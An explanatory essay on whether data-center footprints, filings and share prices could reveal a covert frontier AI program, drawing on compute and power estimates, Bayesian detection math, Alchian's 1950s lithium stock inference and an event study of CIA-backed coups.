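# Could Markets and Economic Footprints Expose a Covert Frontier AI Program?

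## What a secret AI program would need, and what outsiders could see

A covert frontier AI program is an effort to build artificial intelligence at or beyond the best known level while hiding the effort's existence, scale, purpose or results. Developers train such systems by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. They keep tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, which are large buildings filled with computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. This leaves an economic footprint, meaning traces in purchases, power use, construction, employment and spending. Outsiders can look for these traces directly. They can also watch the prices of shares and bets, which move when enough people with money at stake have noticed something.

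Analysts tried both approaches on secret weapons programs during the Cold War, with mixed results. How well either would expose an AI program depends first on who is hiding it and from whom.

### Three kinds of covert program

A state might break an AI agreement by running a secret program. Researchers have drafted several treaties that would halt or cap frontier AI, though none is in force. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes among the possible violations a government with secret data centers and a project unknown to inspectors, "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability). Such a program would have to hide from inspectors who, under these drafts, would have the legal power to count chips, visit sites and interview staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and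 Thiergart, 2024) also considers this kind of program. It favors tracking chips through the supply chain over hunting for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips.

A classified national program may break no agreement. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was such a program. Inspectors have no right to enter, the government can buy its chips lawfully, and the people looking for the program are mostly foreign intelligence services and reporters. No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so any secret government AI project running today would be this kind of program.

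A company might also hide its results from its government or the public. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company whose AI systems have begun to speed up its own research dramatically. The company might keep quiet for fear that the government would shut it down or nationalize it, that competitors would race harder, or that a foreign state would try to steal the system. The essay describes this scenario as somewhat unlikely but plausible. Outsiders could see the company's buildings but would learn little from them, because most of the construction would be over before the speed-up began, and a data center that serves a public chatbot looks much like one that runs a powerful internal system. Outsiders might notice if the company owned far more computing power than its public products needed, but according to the essay, they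 probably wouldn't have the figures to calculate this.

### Four secrets

A program can keep four things secret, and outsiders can discover them separately: its *existence*, its *scale* (in chips, power or money), its *purpose* (what it is for and who will use it), and its *capability* (what the resulting AI can do).

A data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, shows that outsiders can learn some of these facts without the others, even when nobody is running a covert program. The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of the world's large AI data centers. Its *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to those estimates, projects that the site will become one of the largest anywhere. On October 30, 2026, Epoch listed Meta as both the owner and the user of the chips, and marked both entries "speculative". The site's existence is public and its planned scale is roughly clear, but its user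 is a guess. The building provides no evidence of the capability of whatever Meta or someone else may train there. For each case in the following sections, from a 1950s share price to the smuggled chips of 2026, the question is which of the four facts became known: existence, scale, user or capability.

### What a frontier program consumes

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a convenient yardstick. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked it first in the world, at 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, without cooling. The November 6 edition of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic first, at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's newest overview lists Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246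 MW. The 946 MW stage, which Colossus 2 reached in June, is still the more useful yardstick because matching figures for chips, cost and dates exist for it.

**Power and chips.** Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The simplest way to convert megawatts to H100e is to use the power draw of the H100 itself. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that a server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, and in practice draws about 80% of that. Each chip therefore needs about 1 kilowatt, and 10,000 need roughly 10 megawatts before cooling.

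Newer chips do somewhat better. SpaceX's own share-sale filing gives the figures for the first part of Colossus 2, about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* builds its estimate on them:

1. The 210 MW covers the servers. Other computing equipment, such as networking, adds 14%, which brings IT power to 239 MW.
2. Each processor performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 110,000 of them amount to 278,000 H100e.
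3. Dividing 278,000 by 239 gives about 1,160 H100e per megawatt.
4. At that rate 946 MW corresponds to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch's own figure for the site is 1.112 million.

A thousand H100e per megawatt, or a little more, is thus a fair rule for a site full of current Nvidia chips, but it fails badly for other hardware. On the same day in November, Epoch changed its view of which chips were inside a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, and cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its power estimate went only from 199 to 197 MW, so the new figure is about 270 H100e per megawatt. An observer who can measure a site's electricity use but doesn't know its chips can be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of four.

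Data centers also need power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes these add 20% to IT power for large companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% for most others, which would put Colossus 2's total capacity at around 1,300 MW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of a site's capacity.

**Money.** Epoch estimates that the 946 MW stage of Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion. Its general rule is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Few organizations can spend that much without outside funding. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing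 required before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic proposes to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees, a little more than one and a half times the estimated cost of the Colossus 2 stage.

The largest AI data centers take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 took less time than other large sites. Satellite images show workers clearing the land on February 28, 2025. The first cluster of chips was running by October 19, less than eight months later, and the site reached 946 MW eight months after that. Using an existing building saves more time. SpaceXAI put 100,000 processors into a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies*. Someone who checks a region once a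 year could miss a conversion like that from start to finish.

**People.** Specialist staff are the scarcest input and the hardest to count. Scher's estimates of how many researchers matter to frontier AI range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. The number a program needs may well fall because AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a smaller staff leaves fewer traces.

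A single site is an imperfect measure of a whole program, because three companies use Colossus 2 and one of them, Anthropic, also uses several other large data centers. A program that trained its models slowly could also be far smaller than the yardstick. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, spread over two years, needs roughly 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 MW including cooling. Two of the draft agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would ban outright any run that reaches 10²⁷ operations.

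A program that builds slowly, however, risks falling behind. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would increase it elevenfold in two years. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. A classified program or a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying and building, which leaves new traces. A state that breaks a treaty has an easier task if everyone else has stopped, because the frontier stands still and a small program can catch up.

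### Who is watching

**Traders** see prices and whatever companies must disclose. Companies that have sold shares to the public, or are about to, must disclose a lot; the chip count in the conversion above came from a filing for investors. People could bet on Anthropic's value even before its shares were on any exchange. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out, because bettors already knew it had been through a difficult period. A classified government program makes no such filings, so traders could notice it only indirectly, through its suppliers' sales.

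**Journalists** have sources and local knowledge. The *New York Times* first alerted Epoch to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, which Epoch then found in satellite images by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. An insider might also turn to reporters, and could reveal a program's purpose and capabilities, which photographs can't show. But people might not believe the insider. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that a claim such as "our AI is massively speeding up research" would sound like the usual hype to most people.

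**Researchers** outside government work mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch's staff identify a data center by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. They then count the fans on the cooling units to calculate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to estimate the IT power. About 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes adding infrared images and the records of firms that supply data centers with specialized parts. These methods work well for showing that a data center exists and how large it is, if it is above roughly 10 MW, about the smallest size that satellites find reliably. They are much less useful for showing what the data center is used for, because AI companies' deals to rent computing are often secret.

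**Intelligence agencies** can do everything researchers do, with better satellites. They can also intercept communications, recruit informers and follow payments for chip rentals or hiring, so they have the best chance of learning all four secrets. But Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research takes relatively few chips.

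### Why an alarm is not yet a discovery

If one of these observers raises an alarm, how worried people should be depends on how often the method is right and on the base rate, which is how likely a secret program was before any evidence came in.

Take an analyst who thinks there is a 5% chance that a given country has a covert program. The analyst's method has a detection rate of 80%, so it sounds an alarm for four real programs in five. It has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it also sounds for one innocent country in ten. Now imagine 1,000 such countries. Fifty have a program, and the method flags 40 of them. The other 950 have none, and it flags 95 of those. Of 135 alarms, 40 are real:

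$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 30\%$$

The alarm makes a program six times as likely, but there is still probably none. If there is no alarm, the probability of a program falls to about 1%, or 10 in 865, because the method gives no alarm for 10 countries with a program and 855 without.

False alarms are a serious worry because so many innocent sites could look suspicious. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced campuses above 100 MW. The problem is much worse among smaller sites. Parshall looks for the steady, round-the-clock electricity load that AI training produces among the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts. In a national simulation of the building stock, only seven or eight had such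 a load. In a sample of real meters, six of 796 buildings had one, which would scale to about 3,700 of the 492,000. If a single hidden site were among them, an inspector might have to visit a handful of buildings or several thousand. The real meters were a convenience sample, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

Silence loses its value quickly as the detection rate falls. With the same 5% starting point and the same 10% false-alarm rate, the example changes as follows:

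| Detection rate | Probability of a program after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the method flags innocent countries as often as guilty ones, so its result tells the analyst nothing. Real detection rates are hard to find. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. If 46% were the chance of detecting a covert program, finding nothing would lower the probability of one only from 5% to about 3%. Even 46% is a generous estimate, because Epoch's figure describes data centers that mostly don't try to hide.

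A second alarm from an independent method with the same 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate would raise the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 77%. But sources can easily seem more independent than they are. Epoch finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, so an entry in its database and a press article may both come from one press release, and the absence of both may mean only that nobody issued one. The detection rate must also be for the specific secret the analyst is looking for. Satellite images would almost certainly reveal a 900 MW building but cannot show what the AI inside can do, so finding no sign of its capabilities in them, even over a long period, should leave the analyst's 5% estimate unchanged.

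## The lithium company's share price and the hydrogen bomb, 1953–54

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to guess a secret ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. He was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force. Newspapers covered the American tests of the bomb, but RAND's physicists and engineers would not tell the economists what fuel the bomb used.

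A hydrogen bomb releases energy by fusing light atoms together. The first American device, tested in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that its builders had to keep hundreds of degrees below zero. A solid fuel would allow a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry, and one candidate was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium. The United States first tested a bomb with this fuel, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. The explosion had the force of 15 million tons of TNT and remains the largest American nuclear test.

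Alchian described his guess in a 1996 article and a 2000 interview, and *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes both accounts. After a RAND colleague, Herman Kahn, refused to name the fuel, Alchian spent about ten minutes looking up in a government yearbook which companies produced the likely materials, lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices and saw that the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen much more than the others. In January he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within two days the head of RAND told him to suppress it. Alchian recalled that he put the memo away, but Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's *Choice and cost under uncertainty* (2006), wrote that someone confiscated every copy and, as far as anyone can tell, destroyed them.

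Without the memo, the evidence for what Alchian saw is his memory four decades later, which doesn't match the record. In the article, he remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, then stabilizing after a successful test in February. In the interview, he remembered it rising from $2 to around $10 in about September and October. Newhard checked newspaper prices from the time. Lithium Corp. began 1953 at $5.25, fell to $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125. It didn't reach $13 until March 23, 1954, three weeks after the Bravo test, and it kept rising to $28.75 by the end of the year. Alchian was right about February, because it was still February 28 in the United States when the bomb went off. But the signal in early January was far weaker than he remembered, since the share had recovered 46% from its low and was still slightly cheaper than a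 year before.

### How an event study works

Alchian liked to say that he had done the first event study in finance, though he compared the prices by eye. A modern event study uses statistics to measure how much of a share's movement is not explained by its usual behavior and the wider market.

The analyst first estimates the share's normal return from a period before the event. The simplest estimate is the average return over that period. A common alternative, the market model, also uses the return on an index such as the Dow Jones Industrial Average:

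$$\text{normal return} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{market return}$$

Here α is the share's own drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, fitted this model to Lithium Corp.'s daily prices from January to July 1953 and found an α of −0.15% and a β of 0.42. On a day when the Dow rose 1%, the share's expected return would therefore be 0.27%. If the share rose 3%, the other 2.73% would be its abnormal return.

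One day like that proves little, because the share's typical unexplained movement was about 2.5% a day. The analyst therefore adds up the abnormal returns over a longer stretch, called the event window, and compares the total with what chance could produce:

$$t = \frac{\text{sum of abnormal returns over } n \text{ periods}}{\sigma \sqrt{n}}$$

The σ in this formula is the typical unexplained movement in one period. By convention, a result is statistically significant if *t* is above about 2 or below about −2, which happens by chance roughly one time in twenty. In weekly data, Lithium Corp.'s σ was about 4.4 percentage points. Over 16 weeks, random movements of that size typically add up to 4.4 × √16, or about 18 points, so the share had to beat its normal return by about 35 points for the difference to be significant.

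### Two attempts to repeat the result

Newhard tried to reconstruct the study with four companies, one for each material. He left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because radioactive materials were too small a part of their business to affect their share prices. He compared the four companies' raw returns with one another and with the Dow, but did not calculate abnormal returns. The first column below comes from the prices he collected, and the other two are his figures.

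| Company | Material | Dec. 31, 1953 to Feb. 26, 1954 | March 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. of America | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones average | | +5% | +2% | +43% |

Lithium Corp. did best in every period. Its lead was most striking in the two months before Bravo, and Newhard considers this run-up consistent with trading by insiders.

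The movements in March are harder to interpret. The price hardly changed in the first few days after the test, when officials had admitted only to an "atomic device". By March 12 it had risen 24%, two days before the *New York Times* reported that a hydrogen bomb had already exploded. Some traders may have known before the newspapers did, but any of several news stories could also have brought in buyers. On March 7 and 11 the *Times* told its readers to expect a hydrogen bomb test soon, and on March 9 and 10 the *Wall Street Journal* ran stories about the booming market for lithium, one of them about Lithium Corp.'s own $7 million expansion.

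Alchian can't have used prices from March in a memo he wrote in January. Newhard's study shows that an analyst who followed these four shares through 1954 would have picked lithium, but not that the evidence was already there when Alchian says he picked it.

To test the period that Alchian described, Struby estimated normal returns from January to July 1953 and used August to December as the event window. With the simplest model and weekly data, Lithium Corp.'s cumulative abnormal return became significant in mid-November and remained so until mid-December, except for a dip at the end of November. Alchian's guess therefore had some statistical support before the new year.

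The support is fragile. If the estimation period ends in June instead of July, the result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. With the market model, the weekly result is significant in only one week, although the daily data show significant returns for much of late November and early December. The choice of period also matters because the share drifted down between January and July, by about half a percent a week after allowing for the market. The model treats this decline as normal, so if the share had simply held its price in a flat market over the next 16 weeks, it would have shown an "abnormal" return of nearly eight percentage points.

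Struby then added data from April to December 1954 to the estimate of normal returns, and most of the effect before late March 1954 disappeared. The share rose unusually fast in the added months, by an average of 2.75% a week. Including them raises both the return that counts as normal and the estimate of random movement, so the earlier rise looks less unusual. Struby points out that returns in these months may themselves reflect the bomb, as investors gradually took in the news. That seems likely, which makes the estimate from early 1953 the better one. Even so, the finding is weak evidence because it depends on which months are used to estimate normal returns.

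We also don't know how many other shares rose as much. Newhard and Struby compared Lithium Corp. with three companies and the Dow, but neither counted similar rises across the market. In Struby's prices, Lithium Corp. gained more than 20% over a few months in late 1953. With random movements of 4.4 points a week, about one share in six would gain that much in five months by luck alone. Small, volatile shares were common, so many companies with no connection to the bomb probably had similar gains that autumn. The 461% gain in 1954 is much harder to attribute to luck, but by the end of that year newspapers were openly calling lithium a hydrogen bomb material.

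Alchian started with four candidates and only had to decide which was doing best, so he did not have to search the whole market for a suspicious share. This protected him from most false alarms, but it also made success less impressive, since a random choice among four materials would have been right one time in four.

### What investors could already read

Articles had suggested for years that the bomb might contain lithium. In early 1950, Time's *A Touch of Sun* said that lithium would "probably" be an ingredient and suggested lithium hydride, a close relative of the compound in Bravo, as a convenient way to include it. In 1952, *Popular Science* called lithium "the H Bomb metal", mainly because reactors could turn it into tritium, another bomb material. It added that the bomb might also contain lithium itself, but called this pure speculation.

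On January 28, 1954, a month before Bravo, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport than earlier models. The article named the three American producers, Foote Mineral, American Potash & Chemical and Lithium Corp. Newhard includes it in his list of public events, but it creates a problem for Alchian's story. By the end of January the share had risen 49% in a month, to about $7.60, which would have been much stronger evidence for his memo than the modest rise of the previous autumn. But if Alchian wrote that late, he could have found the answer in a newspaper, and if he wrote in early January, before the article appeared, he had only the autumn rise to go on.

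Officials still treated the fuel as a secret. After Bravo's fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, the United States refused to say what the fallout contained because it feared the Soviet Union would learn about the lithium deuteride. But the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb with that fuel seven months earlier. In the spring of 1954, Time's *The Making of the H-Bomb* discussed "lithium-six deuteride" by name. Lithium-6 is the rarer form of lithium, and the one bomb designers wanted.

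Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. *Lithium Resources of North America* (Norton and Schlegel, 1954) reports that American lithium mining grew about eightfold between 1947 and 1953, and attributes most of the demand to greases, ceramics and air conditioning. On November 30, 1953, Lithium Corp. reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier. The significant returns Struby found began about two weeks before that report, so someone who knew the company's accounts could have bought early without knowing about the hydrogen bomb.

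Government orders linked the bomb to the company's accounts. According to Roskill's *Lithium: World Survey of Production and Consumption* (1971), the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, signed contracts in the 1950s to buy substantial amounts of lithium hydroxide from three American producers. It is unclear when these contracts became public. None of the pre-Bravo news reports that Newhard collected mentions one. But the government's need for lithium was growing by then. According to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lithium-6 production began there in August 1953. Right after the Soviet test that month, officials came from Washington to ask how the plant could speed up. Lithium Corp.'s share price turned upward a few weeks later.

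A contract of that size is hard to hide from the people who have to fill it. The $7 million expansion at Bessemer City, North Carolina, cost about three times the company's total sales in 1953. In March 1954 its president attributed the expansion to growing civilian demand. By December a local newspaper, The Eagle (1954), was reporting that the new plant would start production on January 1. Managers, lenders and builders could have guessed that the company had a very large customer. Foote's sales vice president came close to saying so in April 1954. He told the *Journal* that Foote was in the best position in the industry to supply the government, and "You can draw any conclusion you wish from that."

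The price most likely reflected rising sales, expected government orders and a guess that had been in the press since 1950. A leak from the bomb's designers is possible, but the record can be explained without one. Newhard left out Foote, which had so far made only lithium carbonate, although the *Journal* printed its share price too. Comparing the two companies' share prices would be a simple check. If Foote's shares rose alongside Lithium Corp.'s in late 1953, traders were probably betting on lithium in general. If they didn't, the cause was more likely something specific to Lithium Corp., such as its earnings.

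Even if government orders alone had driven the share price, it would not have shown whether the bomb used lithium directly as fuel, because the government also needed lithium to make tritium. Of the four secrets, the program's existence was public before Alchian began. The share price offered at most a clue to capability, since a solid fuel meant a bomb that an aircraft could deliver. No trader could know whether the design would work until the military tested it.

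### Why it took a small company

The method had a chance of working because one of the candidate materials came from a small listed company that produced little else. The effect of a secret on a share price follows a simple rule:

$$\text{percentage price change} \approx \frac{\text{change in probability} \times \text{value at stake}}{\text{market value of the firm}}$$

The value at stake is how much more the whole company would be worth if the secret were true than if it were false. The change in probability is how much investors have raised their estimate of the chance that it is true.

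Lithium Corp. had about 548,000 shares at the end of 1953, worth $2.8 million at $5.125 each. Over the following year the price rose by $23.63 a share, adding about $13 million to the value of those shares. If that whole gain reflected the value of supplying the hydrogen bomb, a rise of 16 percentage points in the probability of large bomb orders would have been worth about $2.1 million. That would have lifted the share price by 74%, almost exactly its gain in the two months before Bravo. Attributing the whole gain to the bomb is generous, because the whole market rose and civilian demand was growing too.

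If the same $13 million were at stake in a company a thousand times larger, the same change in probability would move its share price by 0.07%. Nobody would notice a move that small, because American Smelting's shares typically moved about 1.1% a day for reasons Struby's model couldn't explain. Newhard left out DuPont and Westinghouse for this reason. A hidden order for AI chips would be similarly hard to see in the share price of a company as large as Nvidia. A later study of CIA-backed coups also relied on companies that stood to gain a lot from one secret decision.

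The rule is less useful in reverse. A 74% rise might mean that investors had become 16 percentage points more confident of orders worth $13 million to the company, or 40 points more confident of orders worth $5 million. An analyst can't tell which from the price alone, and so can infer little about the scale of a program without already having a good idea of what the orders would be worth.

The people who know about a large stake must also be able and willing to trade. Newhard notes that the court ruling against trading on inside information came twelve years after Bravo, so an employee or supplier who bought shares in 1953 ran less legal risk than one would today. Lithium Corp. was not on a stock exchange, so dealers traded its shares directly with one another, and newspapers printed the prices they offered to pay. In a market that thin, a few determined buyers could move the price, whether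 they had heard about a government contract or had only read *Popular Science*.

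## Share prices and secret approval of CIA-backed coups

Alchian's lithium guess is a single case. His memo is lost, and there is no known date on which the secret could have leaked. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, 2011) tested the same idea on 22 secret government decisions with known dates. They studied companies whose property a foreign government had seized or threatened, and asked whether their share prices rose when American, British or Belgian officials secretly approved that government's overthrow.

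Companies got their property back after successful coups, so anyone who knew that a coup had been secretly approved had a reason to buy their shares. On average, the shares rose within days of approval, which is good evidence that information leaked. This does not show that someone watching the prices at the time could have discovered the plots.

### Dating the secrets and measuring the stakes

The study covers CIA attempts at regime change for which the planning documents are now public and in which a publicly traded company had property at stake. Attempts in five countries met these conditions. In Iran, Prime Minister Mossadegh had nationalized the oil fields of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. In Guatemala, the Arbenz government had taken land from United Fruit, an American banana company. In the Congo, Patrice Lumumba's government opposed the secession of Katanga, the copper province where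 the Belgian company Union Minière had its mines. Eleven companies in the sample lost property in Cuba, and six lost property in Chile.

The dates come from timelines based on declassified documents, such as an internal CIA history of the Iranian coup and a US Senate inquiry into Chile. A date counts if a head of government, a responsible ministry or an intelligence chief approved a coup, or if officials set aside at least $1 million for one. In Iran, for example, the CIA and its British counterpart MI6 approved the plan on June 19, 1953, Churchill on July 1 and Eisenhower on July 11. The coup began on August 15. Of the 22 decisions, 17 made a coup more likely. The other five canceled or scaled back a plan, which should have lowered the share price. One of the 17 is the killing of Lumumba in January 1961, which stayed secret for almost a month.

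A coup mattered more to some companies than to others, so Dube and colleagues calculated each company's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\text{value of the seized assets}}{\text{market value of the company before the regime took power}}$$

Exposure ranged from 1% for Continental Can to 95% for American Sugar, both in Cuba. It was 15% for United Fruit in Guatemala, 31% for Anglo-Iranian and 34% for Union Minière.

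The rest is an event study like those of Lithium Corp., except that the expected effect grows with exposure:

$$\text{daily return} = \text{normal return} + \gamma \times \text{exposure}$$

The second term applies only in the days after a secret decision. The normal return accounts for movements in the whole market and for three other broad patterns, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies. Multiplying γ by the number of days gives the abnormal return of a hypothetical company that had lost everything it owned. A real company's abnormal return is that figure times its exposure.

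### Approvals and coups compared

Over the four days starting on the day of an approval, the shares of a fully nationalized company would have risen an average of 9.4% more than normal. The table gives the results in percent, with standard errors in parentheses. Estimates at least about twice their standard errors are statistically significant.

| Country | Secret decisions | Four days | Sixteen days | First day after the coup attempt |
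|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 3 | 7.4 (1.8) | 20.2 (7.9) | 7.0 (5.3) |
| Guatemala | 4 | 16.5 (5.3) | 18.6 (16.6) | 22.7 (7.0) |
| Congo | 5 | 22.7 (12.0) | 25.8 (17.2) | 8.7 (9.5) |
| Chile | 4 | 1.7 (2.7) | 1.0 (6.2) | 6.1 (2.5) |
| Cuba | 6 | −1.4 (1.3) | 1.5 (2.6) | −5.5 (1.4) |
| All five | 22 | 9.4 (2.7) | 13.4 (5.2) | |
| Without Cuba | 16 | 12.1 (3.4) | 16.4 (6.5) | 11.8 (4.2) |

The real movements were much smaller. In four days Union Minière's shares gained about 7.6%, United Fruit's 2.4% and Anglo-Iranian's 2.3%. Prices kept drifting upward for about two weeks, as they would if a secret were spreading slowly from a few traders to others.

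In the four countries where the coup succeeded, a single approval raised the affected companies' share prices by 14.6% over 13 days, similar to the 11.8% gain on the first day of the new government. But most of the coups needed several approvals. After subtracting cancellations and compounding the rest, Dube and colleagues estimate that approvals added 42% to the value of a fully nationalized company, more than three times the gain from the coups.

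That ratio is less certain than the finding that prices rose. It assumes that every approval had the average effect and that no other news changed investors' view of a coup. It also depends on the period used to measure the coup's effect on prices. In Iran the gain was 7.0% on the new government's first day but 18.8% over the whole coup. In Guatemala the shares fell over the whole coup, because the officers who first took power did not support returning United Fruit's land.

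Cuba is the exception. The CIA's planned invasion at the Bay of Pigs was so poorly hidden that Kennedy, reading about it in the *New York Times*, remarked that Castro needed no spies in the United States. The paper averaged 2.7 articles a day naming both Cuba and its leader, compared with about one every five days for Guatemala. Approvals may have had no effect on share prices because investors already expected an invasion, or because they expected it to fail. Dube and colleagues could not rule out either explanation. But the affected companies' shares fell after the invasion collapsed in April 1961, so at least some investors must have hoped it would work, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

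### Could something other than a leak explain the rises?

The price rises could instead reflect public news, since governments tend to approve coups during a crisis. Controlling for the number of *Times* articles and for 28 public events, such as elections and nationalizations, lowers the four-day estimate from 9.4% to 7.2%, which is still significant. A stricter test excludes every day on which the *Times* named both the country and its leader, which removes more than two-thirds of the data, including all the Congolese decisions. Dube and colleagues report a 12.5% rise on the remaining days. The estimates for the four remaining countries average only 9.3%, but that is still higher than the 6% for the same countries when all days are included.

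The test is weaker than it sounds, because it counts a day as news-free if that day's articles about Iran didn't mention Mossadegh. An earlier draft, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2009), excluded days with any article naming the country. By that standard, Iran had only 15 news-free days in more than two years, and none was an approval day. Also, Anglo-Iranian's shares traded in London and Union Minière's in Antwerp, where investors read other newspapers.

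If the shares had been rising throughout these periods, other dates would show similar gains. Dube and colleagues moved all the dates forward or backward by between five days and a year. None of the 18 sets of false dates produced an effect above 4%, and none was significant. Similar companies in the same industries showed no significant rise after the real dates either.

Some of the best evidence comes from coup plans that were never carried out. Decisions to start or stop these plans moved share prices by 13.4% in four days, and the shares of a fully nationalized company fell 11.7% after a cancellation. A general expectation of a coup would not explain why prices fell when officials secretly called one off.

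Having only 22 decisions is a more serious problem, because a few lucky dates could produce a large average. Dube and colleagues therefore also ranked each four-day return against the company's returns in a calmer period, before the nationalizing government took power. By chance, about 11 of the 22 should have been above the median and about two in the top tenth. The actual counts were 18 and eight. The odds of results that extreme are about 1 in 300 for the first count and 1 in 900 for the second.

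The individual countries are much less secure:

- The Congo has the largest effect, but allowing for public events cuts it from 22.7% to 12.0%, which is no longer significant. Belgium called off its operation on the same day that Lumumba's house arrest became public.
- Iran's three approvals came within about three weeks. Allowing for the general trend in the surrounding days halves the effect, to 3.6%, and it too loses significance.
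- Guatemala's four-day effect survives all these checks, but it comes from one company and four dates.

The choice of companies also affects the result. In the first draft, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2008) used only the most exposed company in each of four countries, leaving out the Congo, and found an average real rise of 1.7%, with a standard error of 0.7. When they added less exposed companies, the estimates for Chile and Cuba turned slightly negative. In the 2009 draft, the average effect was close to zero when every company counted equally. One would expect this if only companies with a lot at stake reacted, but it also means the result depends on a handful of shares.

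The study's reliance on documents released decades later is harder to fix. Indonesia seized foreign property and was the target of a CIA-backed rebellion, but the study had to leave it out because the planning documents were still secret. If governments are more willing to release files on plots that had already leaked, the sample overstates how much such plots leak on average. On the other hand, the researchers took their dates from official timelines and applied a fixed rule, which left them little room to pick days when prices had happened to rise.

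### Who could have traded

Many people had both the information and a reason to use it. CIA director Allen Dulles had sat on United Fruit's board. Thomas Cabot was at different times a State Department official and the head of United Fruit, and his brother John was the official responsible for Latin America during much of the planning. Anglo-Iranian may have proposed the Iranian coup, according to Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA officer involved in it. The Belgian minister for African affairs, who helped plan the operation against Lumumba, was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator.

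The study provides no evidence against any particular person, though Slate suggested that the trader might have been "one of the Dulleses, Cabots, or others in the know". Dube and colleagues had daily prices and, for some companies, trading volume, but no records of who bought the shares. Volume rose after the secret decisions, which is consistent with a leak but doesn't identify its source. A minister could have told a banker, or a company manager could have noticed preparations that followed the approval. The same uncertainty applies to bets placed with secret knowledge in 2026.

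The rises were small enough to suggest that the secret did not spread far. As in the lithium case, dividing a share's rise by the fraction of the company at stake gives the change in investors' estimate of the probability, here of a successful coup. Using a more detailed version of this calculation, the 2008 draft found that an average approval raised that estimate by about 4 percentage points in Chile, 11 in Iran and 14 in Guatemala. If most investors had known that a president had just ordered a coup, they would probably have raised their estimates by more.

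### Confirming a leak and spotting one

The researchers knew when each secret decision had happened and checked whether the price moved. An observer in 1953 would have seen only the price and would have had to guess whether a secret decision had moved it. That is much harder, because share prices move all the time for other reasons.

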